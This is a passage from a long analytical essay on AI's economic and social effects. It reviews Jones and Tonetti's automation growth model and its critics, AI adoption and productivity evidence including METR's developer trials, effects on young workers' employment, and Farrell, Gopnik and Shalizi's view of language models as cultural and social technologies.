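The headline estimate has also changed. In the January draft, a freeze in 1950 eliminated essentially all later TFP growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation. Automation seems to have been a large part of growth, but the 87 percent figure is too precise.

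One of their figures still illustrates weak links well. They estimate that people did only about a fifth of the tasks in 2023 but earned 58 percent of the income.

### Two simulations

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. More output funds more research, which improves machines, and better machines then take over more tasks in both production and research. In the March 2026 draft, the latest full version, they simulate this process under two assumptions.

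In the first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, people are only 13 percent richer than they would have been with steady growth.

In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. As with Ord's singularity, this means the model stops being usable around then.

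The numbers are still changing. Jones's May slides for a talk titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), the same title as his survey article, showed growth reaching 13 percent in the fast case, up from 9.6 percent in March, while the slow case hardly changed.

Whether growth eventually explodes in the model depends on a quantity called Φ, which has to be greater than 1. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation:

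Φ ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of output

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. In the slow case, people improve by 0.5 percent a year, the automation rate is 1.7 percent and output grows by 3 percent, including population growth. Φ is then just below 1. In the fast case, the automation rate is about 4 percent and Φ is about 2.

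The slow case is therefore very close to the threshold for an explosion. An automation rate of 1.75 percent would be enough to cross it, and ChatGPT's estimates can't be trusted to a twentieth of a point. In the January draft, the corresponding case was on the other side of the threshold. This matters less than it might seem, because even an explosion would take a very long time to build up from such a slow start. Jones and Tonetti also use the slow case to compare a world in which machines eventually do everything with one in which about 3 percent of tasks always need people, and the two are indistinguishable for 75 years. For anyone alive today, the speed of automation matters much more than whether it is ever complete.

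### Is the automation too slow?

Critics attack this point. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, calls the model a very reasonable account of past growth but doubts that it will change any AI optimist's mind. He says there is nothing particularly "AI" about it and that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. He was writing about the January draft, which had no fast case, but most of his objections also apply to the later version.

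One objection is about where research goes. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern. But when one task holds back all the others, whoever automates it stands to make a fortune, so researchers and investors should concentrate on those tasks. This is a good objection, but a large financial incentive doesn't always bring quick results. Jones's example is self-driving cars. Driving is one of the most common jobs in the world, and companies have been working on automating it for more than twenty years, since the 2005 DARPA race for driverless vehicles.

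Coey also objects that the model has only one kind of idea, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves everything else. The simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues gives software research its own feedback loop, which is partly why it reaches a singularity much sooner. Coey also doubts that numbers estimated from the past forty years will stay the same. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, new ideas may become easier to reach than the model assumes.

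His most interesting suggestion is to add digital workers to the model, as a third way of doing a task besides ordinary machines and people. Companies could add digital workers as fast as they could buy chips, whereas the human workforce grows by about 1 percent a year. But however many there are, digital workers only help with a weak link, such as wiring an old building, if they can do it. In the equations, a digital worker that can do a task is the same as a machine that has become good at it, so his objection amounts to saying that automation will be faster than Jones and Tonetti think.

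In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, expecting robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people will probably still do for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. The remaining weak links would then be things like energy, and the value of σ for human work would no longer matter. Bayesian Investor adds that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect on them.

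The point about the data is fair. The speed of recent progress also makes the slow case hard to defend for computer work. But Bayesian Investor's evidence for robots is mostly the growth of METR's time horizons, which come from software tasks. The post simply asserts that the pattern carries over to physical work.

Critics also object that the model has a fixed list of tasks, although the economy keeps inventing new ones. Jones and Tonetti chose this deliberately. They define tasks broadly, so that tilling the soil is one task whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor, and they treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. They point out that with weak links, an extra essential task could even lower output, because it could hold up the rest. They also tried a version that allows new kinds of goods, which they say gave many of the same predictions but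 was much more complicated.

Their main defence is historical. Many inventions of the past 150 years automated parts of research as well as production, as Jones notes in his survey article, yet American growth stayed near 2 percent. Someone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become might easily have predicted an economic explosion. Jones and Tonetti regard their two cases as extremes and expect something in between.

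Suppose that half of all tasks progressed like the computer industry and half like the rest of business. By the logic of weak links, growth would be below the average of the two and closer to the slow half, because the fast half would soon become so cheap that further progress there would add little. Rapid progress in programming and mathematics is therefore a weaker guide to economic growth than slower progress in building, nursing or repairs would be.

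### The tasks that are left

In May 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, then "everyone does the 10 percent". Gans quotes him in *The Last Ten Per Cent* and gives the example of a lawyer who no longer spends hours reviewing routine documents and has more time to understand what the client wants. She can also take on more clients, but only as many as she has time to listen to, however fast the software reads.

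This is roughly what to expect from a powerful tool that lacks general intelligence. It does some tasks at almost no cost and leaves others to people, including some that nobody would have thought difficult. Jones says that computers can invert matrices very quickly, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Language models have their weakest record on those judgments. If models stay bad at them, the judgments will remain weak links even in work done entirely on a computer.

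As in AI research, quick learning would remove these weak links with or without understanding. But if a system had no hands, people would still have to do the plumbing, however much the system understood.

Automation could raise incomes greatly even without an explosion. Suppose machines eventually do 95 percent of all tasks, up from 81 percent, at practically no cost, and the other 5 percent always need people. If everyone concentrates on that 5 percent, Jones and Tonetti's equations imply that income per person would rise to about eight times today's level. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, perhaps half a percent a year. Over a century, the eightfold rise would average about 2 percent a year, which is what Americans are used to. Over 25 years, it would average about 9 percent a year, faster than the United States has ever grown for so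 long.

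## How fast is AI changing output and work?

The gains in these models come only after firms have put AI to use, which can take much longer than building better AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that it will take decades. The essay appeared two weeks after *AI 2027* and became the best-known alternative to it. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the economy as electricity and the internet did, through many slow decisions by people and organisations, though the changes may still be large.

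### Four stages at different speeds

Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank with the same title as the essay, divides the path from a better model to a changed economy into four stages:

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | A large language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of how much it helps users | Making a capable system reliable |
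| Early adoption | People creating simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, one company trains a new model, another builds a legal research tool on it, and then someone has to persuade law firms to use the tool. The new model can reach hundreds of millions of people in a day. Law firms are slower to adopt the tool because each firm has to find out which questions it can trust the tool with, decide who answers for the tool's mistakes, and perhaps stop billing by the hour.

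Narayanan thinks slow adoption also limits how fast models improve. He argues that developers have already used most of the text on the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on the road. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are a counterexample, since models can practise proofs without being used by customers. He may still be right about work that no program can check.

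Benchmarks measure only the first stage, and Narayanan considers them a poor guide to the others. Models can pass the bar exam, but that doesn't show they can do a lawyer's daily work. A model can also be capable without being reliable. GPT-5's time horizon, for example, was much shorter at 80 percent success than at 50 percent. An employer who can't tell which attempts failed has to check them all, and that may cost as much as doing the work.

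Recent evidence supports him. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee. These are one organisation's tasks, and a model that falls short of that standard can still be very useful to the person supervising it.

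His other example is radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Narayanan points out that projections instead show the profession growing for decades. He says this growth doesn't seem to depend on anything in particular that radiologists do better than AI, and wonders whether jobs are more than bundles of tasks. If they are, that would be a problem for the task-based models, though those models can also explain the growth if faster readings lead doctors to order more scans.

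### Electric motors and the J-curve

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared computers, which then seemed to have done little for productivity, with the electric motor. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Owners had to put machines where the shaft could reach them, often on several floors. When electricity came, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts. The large gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and could build single-storey factories with the machines in the order the work required.

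Those gains came about forty years after the first central power station opened in 1881. In the 1920s, TFP growth in American manufacturing was about 5 percentage points a year higher than in the previous decade, and the spread of the smaller motors could account for roughly half of the increase. Part of the delay was rational, since few owners would tear down a working factory to save on power. According to Arena Magazine, firms often have to redesign themselves from the ground up to benefit fully from a new technology.

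Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, has used David's comparison since 1993, according to You On AI Field Guide's *The Electric Motor Transition*. He, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later described a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity dips and then rises, tracing a J on a graph. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year reorganising the work around AI. The firm makes 90 units that year, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The new procedures are a valuable asset, but the official statistics mostly don't count them as output. A few years later, the procedures let the same 100 people make 120 units, and measured productivity rises to 20 percent above its original level.

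Acemoglu, whose growth estimate is low, agrees about the cause. In a piece that Fortune quotes, he wrote that gains from any technology require "organizational adjustment, a range of complementary investments" and better skills.

The J-curve describes electrification well, but using it as a forecast is risky. Whenever a technology disappoints, its supporters can say that the investment hasn't produced returns yet. To test this claim, economists would have to measure how much firms spend on reorganisation, which is hard because most of that spending is ordinary staff time.

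### Can AI help with its own adoption?

AI agents can help a company adopt AI, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them. An agent can read a company's procedures, connect a model to the accounting system, rewrite old software and answer employees' questions at any hour. If agents do this work well, electrification is a misleading precedent for how quickly companies will adopt AI.

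Software shows signs of this. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that better models don't remove the work of building products, citing social media feeds, which still need around a million lines of code besides the model that ranks the posts. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from May 2026, answers that models now write much of that kind of code, including about 90 percent of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It also disputes their comparison of AI with the personal computer, which people had to buy, arguing that search engines, social media and smartphones took off in years rather than decades. It further argues that slow adoption is evidence about the institutions rather than the technology. But it concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

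Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered some earlier critics in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025. They argue that many of the barriers lie outside AI systems, so better AI doesn't remove them. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. An agent might write replacement software, but someone would still have to pay for it, certify it and switch over without grounding planes. They make the same argument about AI that improves its own design, although they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts doing this.

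They add that AI often speeds up steps that weren't causing the delay, because earlier software had already made those steps fast. In law, opposing sides may also use some of the savings to file more documents against each other. If both sides file twice as many, neither client is better off.

This answer is convincing for hospitals, courts and airports, where many people have to agree before anything changes, but much less so for a programmer or a small online business, where one person can decide to hand work to an AI agent immediately. So adoption should be quick in some places and slow in others, and averages for the whole economy will hide much of the difference.

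Narayanan and Kapoor call their central claim very weak, almost a tautology, and say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of it. The claim is easier to test if it is read as predicting that AI's large economic effects will take decades. Large effects on productivity or employment within a few years would then count against it.

### How many people and firms use AI?

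Between August 2024 and November 2025, the share of American workers who used generative AI for their jobs rose from 33 to 41 percent, and the share of adults who used it outside work rose from 36 to 50 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026).

Firms lag behind workers in using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on a Census Bureau survey, reports that 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one part of their business around the end of 2025. That figure counts a five-person restaurant the same as a large bank. Weighting firms by employment raises it to 32 percent. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used AI. That still leaves a gap between firms and workers, probably in part because some employees use chatbots at companies that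 haven't adopted AI.

It is hard to tell how fast the number of firms using AI is growing, because in November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether they used it in any business function. The earlier and later figures therefore aren't comparable (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the old question, adoption rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025 (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026). Under the new one, it stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December to early May (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Between 20 and 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and there is some reason to believe them, because firms' plans at the start of 2025 turned out to be about right. Even so, this is steady growth, much slower than the models'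 improvement over the same months.

Narayanan and Kapoor care more about how much people use AI than how many use it. The study they rely on found that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. This raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percent, which implies AI made those hours about 25 percent more productive. Similarly, most American doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

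Firms that had adopted AI also used it narrowly, with 57 percent using it in three or fewer functions. A survey by Epoch AI suggests that workers find the results usable, since they kept about two thirds of AI outputs with at most minor edits and reworked only 5 percent heavily or almost from scratch. Epoch AI concludes that people and AI are dividing up tasks, and that jobs are not being automated wholesale.

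One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples is evidence of both slow and fast diffusion. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 chose automatically when to reason. Most people had apparently never found the menu for selecting these models, and the change to the product immediately removed the need to find it.

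Surveys also count how many people use AI, not how much work they give it. A programmer who runs agents all night counts as one user, the same as someone who asks for a recipe. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI, which suggests that existing customers are using it far more heavily. There seem to be no figures on working hours recent enough to confirm this.

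### Does AI make programmers faster?

Programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily, so gains should show up in their work first. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. Each developer listed real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, though the developers thought it had made them about 20 percent faster.

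The confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent longer, so the slowdown could have been slight. The more lasting result is how badly the developers misjudged their own work. Anders Humlum, an economist who studies AI and jobs, told Fortune that many real tasks aren't as easy as typing into ChatGPT. These developers also knew their projects so well that explaining a change to a model could take longer than making it themselves.

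METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. This time, tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

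A small example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them and does nothing for the rest. The true saving is 15 percent. If she keeps those three tasks for herself and submits the other seven, the trial finds no saving at all. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but it can't say by how much. (The lower pay, down from $150 an hour, may also have put some people off.)

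People report much larger gains when asked directly. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and to produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. The gain in value is smaller because people also use AI for low-value work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week without AI, even though the project hardly needed one.

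Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents thought that AI was raising the value of their work by 30 percent in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with it. Both findings could be true, since the people and the measures were different, but those developers misjudged their own speed, which makes the survey harder to trust. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain, and concluded that the two whose work it could see publicly were exaggerating.

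In November 2026 METR tried to avoid the problem of missing tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, and METR randomly assigned each an AI model to use. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, which is 1.8 times as fast (METR, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure AI's total effect. But if switching to a newer model can nearly halve the time a task takes, we can't use the slowdown of early 2025 to judge AI's effect today, at least for tasks like this one, where progress can be measured by timing the program.

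Faster programming doesn't necessarily make a company faster. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, a blog post, cites the DORA research programme on software teams, which has linked AI adoption to more frequent delivery but also to less stable software. The post argues that deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it still limit most teams. The same weak-link effect seems to operate at Anthropic, where the volume of code has grown far more than the pace of research.

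The evidence on other jobs is older. The trials behind the growth estimates tested assistants from 2023 or earlier, and nobody seems to have run a comparable trial of current agents in accounting, law or administration.

### Productivity across the economy

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. That is about 1.2 percent in three months. The bureau first estimated the annual rate at 3.6 percent. The revision of 1.3 points is nearly twice what Aghion and Bunel expect AI to add in a year, so a single quarter's figure is weak evidence of AI's effect.

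Longer periods are more informative. Output per hour was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. That is a real improvement, but it only returns growth to about its 2.2 percent average since 1947, and the period began three years before ChatGPT came out. Output per hour can also rise without any change in total factor productivity (TFP), because it includes the effect of giving workers more equipment.

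The bureau doesn't estimate how much of the growth comes from AI, and economists haven't agreed on a figure. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on the whole economy is still hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations. They surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public, and the median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year around 2030. Official and private forecasters typically expect about 2 percent. If AI accounted for the whole difference, it would be adding about half a percentage point to annual growth.

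An effect of that size could already be in the data. Suppose AI is now involved in 5 percent of working hours, somewhat above the highest estimate for 2024, and makes people 50 percent more productive during those hours. Productivity would then be 2.5 percent higher than without AI, or about 0.6 points a year over the four years since ChatGPT appeared. That matters a great deal to national income but is small enough to be hard to distinguish from data revisions and the effects of recessions. The figures do rule out a general productivity boom on the scale of explosive growth.

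According to the same release, workers received 52.7 percent of output as pay and benefits, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. That is consistent with machines replacing people, but labour's share had been falling since about 2000, long before language models could have affected it.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence on jobs comes from three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In 2025 they reported a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development. The decline followed the spread of generative AI. Older workers in the same occupations were hardly affected.

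The 13 percent decline is relative to employment of young people in less exposed occupations. If that had grown by 5 percent, for example, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by about 9 percent. Firms may also have cut jobs without dismissing that many people, since not replacing those who leave is easier than firing anyone. This affects the young most because they are the ones looking for a first job. Beginners may also be easier to replace because their knowledge comes mainly from courses and textbooks, which models are trained on, while older colleagues know things about the firm that nobody has written down.

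Other studies that seem to contradict this mostly measure something else. Martha Gimbel and her colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations in the United States was broadly stable. Both findings can be right. Suppose that 8 percent of workers are aged 22 to 25 and that a quarter of those are in highly exposed occupations. A 13 percent decline in that group is only about one job in 400, which is too few to change the overall mix noticeably but would still be very bad for new computer science graduates.

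A more serious doubt is that Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it wasn't related to whether the employer had adopted generative AI. If AI caused the decline, the largest cuts should be at the firms that use it. Karger and colleagues note that broader changes in demand, in the supply of workers or in how firms organise tasks might explain the pattern. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, for example, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

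The Danish result doesn't fully rule out AI as a cause of the fall in hiring, because AI can reduce hiring even at firms that don't use it. A translation agency might stop hiring when its customers start using chatbots. Another firm might hold back on recruiting because its managers expect AI to do the work soon. Both firms would count as non-adopters. If such cases explain the fall in hiring, it should be concentrated in particular kinds of business, which researchers could check.

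Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there haven't fallen. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found rising wages in exposed roles. If firms simply needed fewer people, one would expect pay to weaken along with employment. Karger and colleagues suggest that firms may be using fewer but more experienced workers. That could raise average pay without anyone getting a raise. For example, a team of two juniors on $60,000 and two seniors on $140,000 earns $100,000 on average, and if one junior leaves, the average rises to about $113,000. To find out whether AI is pushing pay down, researchers would need to follow the same people over time.

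So young people in exposed occupations have had a harder time in at least two countries, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause. All four studies date from 2025 or early 2026 and mostly describe the effects of chatbots and early coding agents, so they can't show what employers did once agents could complete a week's work.

### Tools or substitutes?

Job losses alone don't show that a machine is a general substitute for workers. The tractor is a tool, and it helped eliminate most farm jobs. Farm workers found other jobs because a tractor is useless in a shop or an office. A general substitute could do those jobs too, so one would expect employment and pay to weaken in many unrelated occupations at once, among experienced workers as well as beginners. That pattern would be evidence against the view that language models are mere tools, but so far nobody has found it.

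The decline among young workers is compatible with either view. The rate of improvement is harder to reconcile with the view that AI is an ordinary tool, since no new version of the spreadsheet nearly halved the time people needed for a day's work. Some developers also turn down paid work because they would have to do it without AI, which is unusual, although a carpenter might refuse to give up power tools.

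The claim that models can already replace most office workers is harder to reconcile with the evidence. Models that could do this would cost far less than a salary, and competition should lead firms to use them throughout the business and push down pay in jobs exposed to AI. Instead, most firms that have AI use it in a few functions, and average wages in exposed sectors have held up. Slow adoption could explain both facts for a while, but it can't explain why the best models failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee, because the researchers had already given them the work.

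## What would they do to society if they are a cultural technology rather than minds?

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that language models belong with print, markets and bureaucracies, and that calling them intelligent agents is a mistake. In the eighteenth century, advances in printing spread new ideas quickly and played an important part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. Much of print's effect on Europe would not have shown up in employment and output figures.

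### Summaries of what people know

A cultural technology changes how ideas pass from one person to another, as writing and sound recording did. A social technology coordinates people who don't know each other, and the standard example is a market price. If frost kills coffee plants in Brazil, the price of coffee rises, and people in Oslo buy a little less without hearing about the frost. The price is useful because it leaves out almost everything. Farrell and colleagues call such summaries "lossy", and losing that information can do harm. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market.

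On this view, a language model connects people through text much as prices connect them through trade. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants, without either side noticing. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, compares the models to the card catalogues readers once used to look up books, and says that fearing a superintelligent model is about as sensible as fearing that a catalogue will go feral. He borrows a distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with them, and intellect, which a community stores and hands down. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned to use it. Shalizi thinks language models likewise offer access to stored intellect.

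Farrell and colleagues say that language models, unlike people and other animals, can't act on a changing world, build a picture of it, correct that picture when the evidence contradicts it, or take up new goals. *LLMs as cultural technologies*, a blog post with excerpts from Farrell's newsletter, traces this to earlier work by Gopnik and two colleagues, who argued that language models can't innovate usefully because they have no direct contact with the world. The argument is related to the one about the octopus on the cable, but it concerns discovery rather than meaning. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could have these abilities one day, since brains do.

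### Why this could make the effects larger

Gopnik argues that a cultural technology can change society more than a new intelligent agent can, although people often take "just a tool" to mean that not much will change. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, she says that a kitten is a genuinely intelligent agent and adding one to the world changes very little, whereas print changed the world radically. A new way of sharing knowledge affects what everyone who uses it can do.

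This works as a reply to anyone who thinks only minds matter. It doesn't show that language models will be as important as print, because people remember the cultural technologies that transformed societies and forget the others. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Wikipedia as a new cultural technology whose effects may be limited.

In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell contrasts this idea with both *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology. He borrows Shalizi's suggestion that the Industrial Revolution is the "singularity", already under way for two centuries, and that markets and bureaucracies are its vast inhuman systems. He argues that new technology spreads slowly partly because people fight over how to reorganise society around it and who should benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect it to spread slowly but, as Farrell notes,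 make few specific predictions about the social consequences.

### What the summaries leave out

Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) develops the theory by examining who gains and who loses from a given simplification. Their best example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. The market sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. To use invented figures, suppose the top grade had to be 90 percent clean and sold for $1.00 a bushel, while the next grade sold for 80 cents. One farmer brings grain that is 98 percent clean and gets $1.00 a bushel. Another brings an equal load that is 84 percent clean and gets 80 cents. The owner of the grain elevator mixes the two loads into a batch that is 91 percent clean and sells it all for $1.00 a bushel. Elevator owners did profit by mixing grades. Farmers knew they were losing money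 but found it hard to explain how, because the rules looked purely technical.

Farrell and Shalizi expect language models to cause disputes like this that are even harder to describe, because nobody can say exactly which details a model drops. In general, though, a statistical model tends to do worse on cases that are rare in its data, because developers train it to do well on average. A government agency asks for public comments on a proposed rule mainly to learn about problems nobody had thought of. If it used a model to summarise thousands of comments, the summary would capture the common complaints but might miss the one comment that described such a problem.

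But few agencies have the staff to read 100,000 comments carefully. A current model can read each one separately and flag any that makes a point not already on a list. Even if it overlooks some of them, the agency may miss less than it does today.

Farrell and Shalizi's argument about government is stronger. They argue that much of an official's work consists of choosing between goals that have no common measure, which is their answer to enthusiasts who think AI could replace officials and carry out a leader's orders exactly. During the Second World War, for example, the American War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. A computer, however intelligent, could have found the best plan only after someone had made the political decision of how many refrigerators a tank was worth.

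AI would not necessarily give rulers a clear view of what their subordinates do, either. Leaders in Beijing have judged provincial officials by statistics such as GDP growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate the figures. If the leaders relied on reports written by a language model, officials would have a reason to fill the files with documents that made those reports flattering. Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies with AI will be harder to control than enthusiasts hope or critics fear.

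### Will everyone write the same thing?

A model that favours common patterns could make a culture more uniform. Farrell and colleagues point out that people had the same argument about earlier systems. The sociologist Max Weber feared that bureaucracy and markets would make life more uniform, while John Stuart Mill thought trade would expose people to other ways of living.

In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser measured the effect in writing. They asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers could get AI ideas. Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored about 8 percent higher for novelty, and the least creative writers improved the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were about a tenth more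 similar to one another than the unaided ones, on a scale based on how much similarity varied among the unaided stories.

So each writer had a good reason to use the model, even though readers as a group got less variety. The experiment shows that individual work can improve while culture becomes less varied. It can't show how much today's varied uses narrow what people write, because it used one model from 2023 and a standard request for ideas.

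Farrell and colleagues also describe how the models could increase variety. Developers could build many models with different perspectives and have them argue, or use them to find connections between fields that no one person knows. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) reports a similar exchange of perspectives within single models. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, its written reasoning starts to resemble a debate, with one voice proposing an idea and another questioning it. Strengthening this pattern improved the answers. But voices from one model may still share its blind spots, just as copies of one automated researcher would.

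### Readers, writers and owners

Writers and publishers need each other, but each profits when the other's work is cheap. Farrell and colleagues expect language models to make this old conflict worse, because the models can process everything at once and a few companies own them.

AI summaries in web search may reduce visits to other websites. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when Google showed an AI summary, and in 15 percent when it didn't. They clicked on a source cited in the summary only 1 percent of the time. Google showed summaries for about 18 percent of searches. If the summaries caused the whole difference, they reduced clicks on ordinary results by about 8 percent overall, and would reduce them by nearly half if every search had one. The true effect may be smaller,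 because Google tends to show summaries for questions with short answers, and people might have clicked less on those anyway.

A website funded by advertising loses income when people read the summary instead of visiting, even though the summary may depend on what the site published. *Notes on a World with Generative AI* (Askitas, 2025), a discussion paper from the labour economics institute IZA, extends this problem to the training of later models. Models learned to program partly from answers that people posted on the website Stack Overflow. If programmers ask a model instead, and firms replace some of the programmers, fewer people write new answers. Later models then have to learn more from text that earlier models generated.

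Askitas warns that this could lead to "model collapse", in which errors build up from one generation of models to the next. For example, suppose one document in a thousand mentions a folk remedy. If a model that matches this rate perfectly writes a thousand new documents, there is a 37 percent chance that none mentions the remedy. If none does, and the next model learns only from those documents, the remedy is lost for good. Common facts survive, so the losses again fall on unusual ones.

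The danger of model collapse depends on whether developers throw the old text away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that, for a simple statistical model, the error grows with every generation if each one learns only from the output of the last. If developers add the synthetic data to the original data instead, the error never exceeds about 1.6 times its starting level. Developers keep their old data, so a complete collapse seems unlikely. But an archive from 2022 contains nothing about a program released in 2027, so someone still has to find out how that program fails and write it down.

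Askitas has a similar worry about people. Junior analysts learn by writing bad drafts and summarising dull documents, tasks that firms can hand to a model. He suggests taxing firms that replace junior staff with models, or paying people to write good training data. The tax would be hard to design, since a firm may hire fewer juniors because it has fewer customers.

Whether control stays with a few companies depends partly on the price of good models. Farrell and Shalizi note that if small, cheap models can do most of what the large ones do, power will be less centralised. The steep fall in the cost of solving ARC puzzles suggests this could happen. But a company that owns the search page or the office software can still decide which model people use.

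### Who makes the rules?

Other inventions helped make earlier cultural and social technologies tolerable. Editors, peer review and libel law did this for print, and deposit insurance did it for banking. Farrell and colleagues stress that people had to campaign for all of these and keep revising them.

A few rules of this kind already exist. Askitas mentions that the publisher Elsevier lets authors use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the text. In June 2025, several Chinese companies switched off chatbot features during the national university entrance exam so that students couldn't photograph the questions and get answers. The exam restriction was far easier to enforce because a handful of companies controlled the chatbots and the exam lasted four days, whereas Elsevier mostly has to trust its authors.

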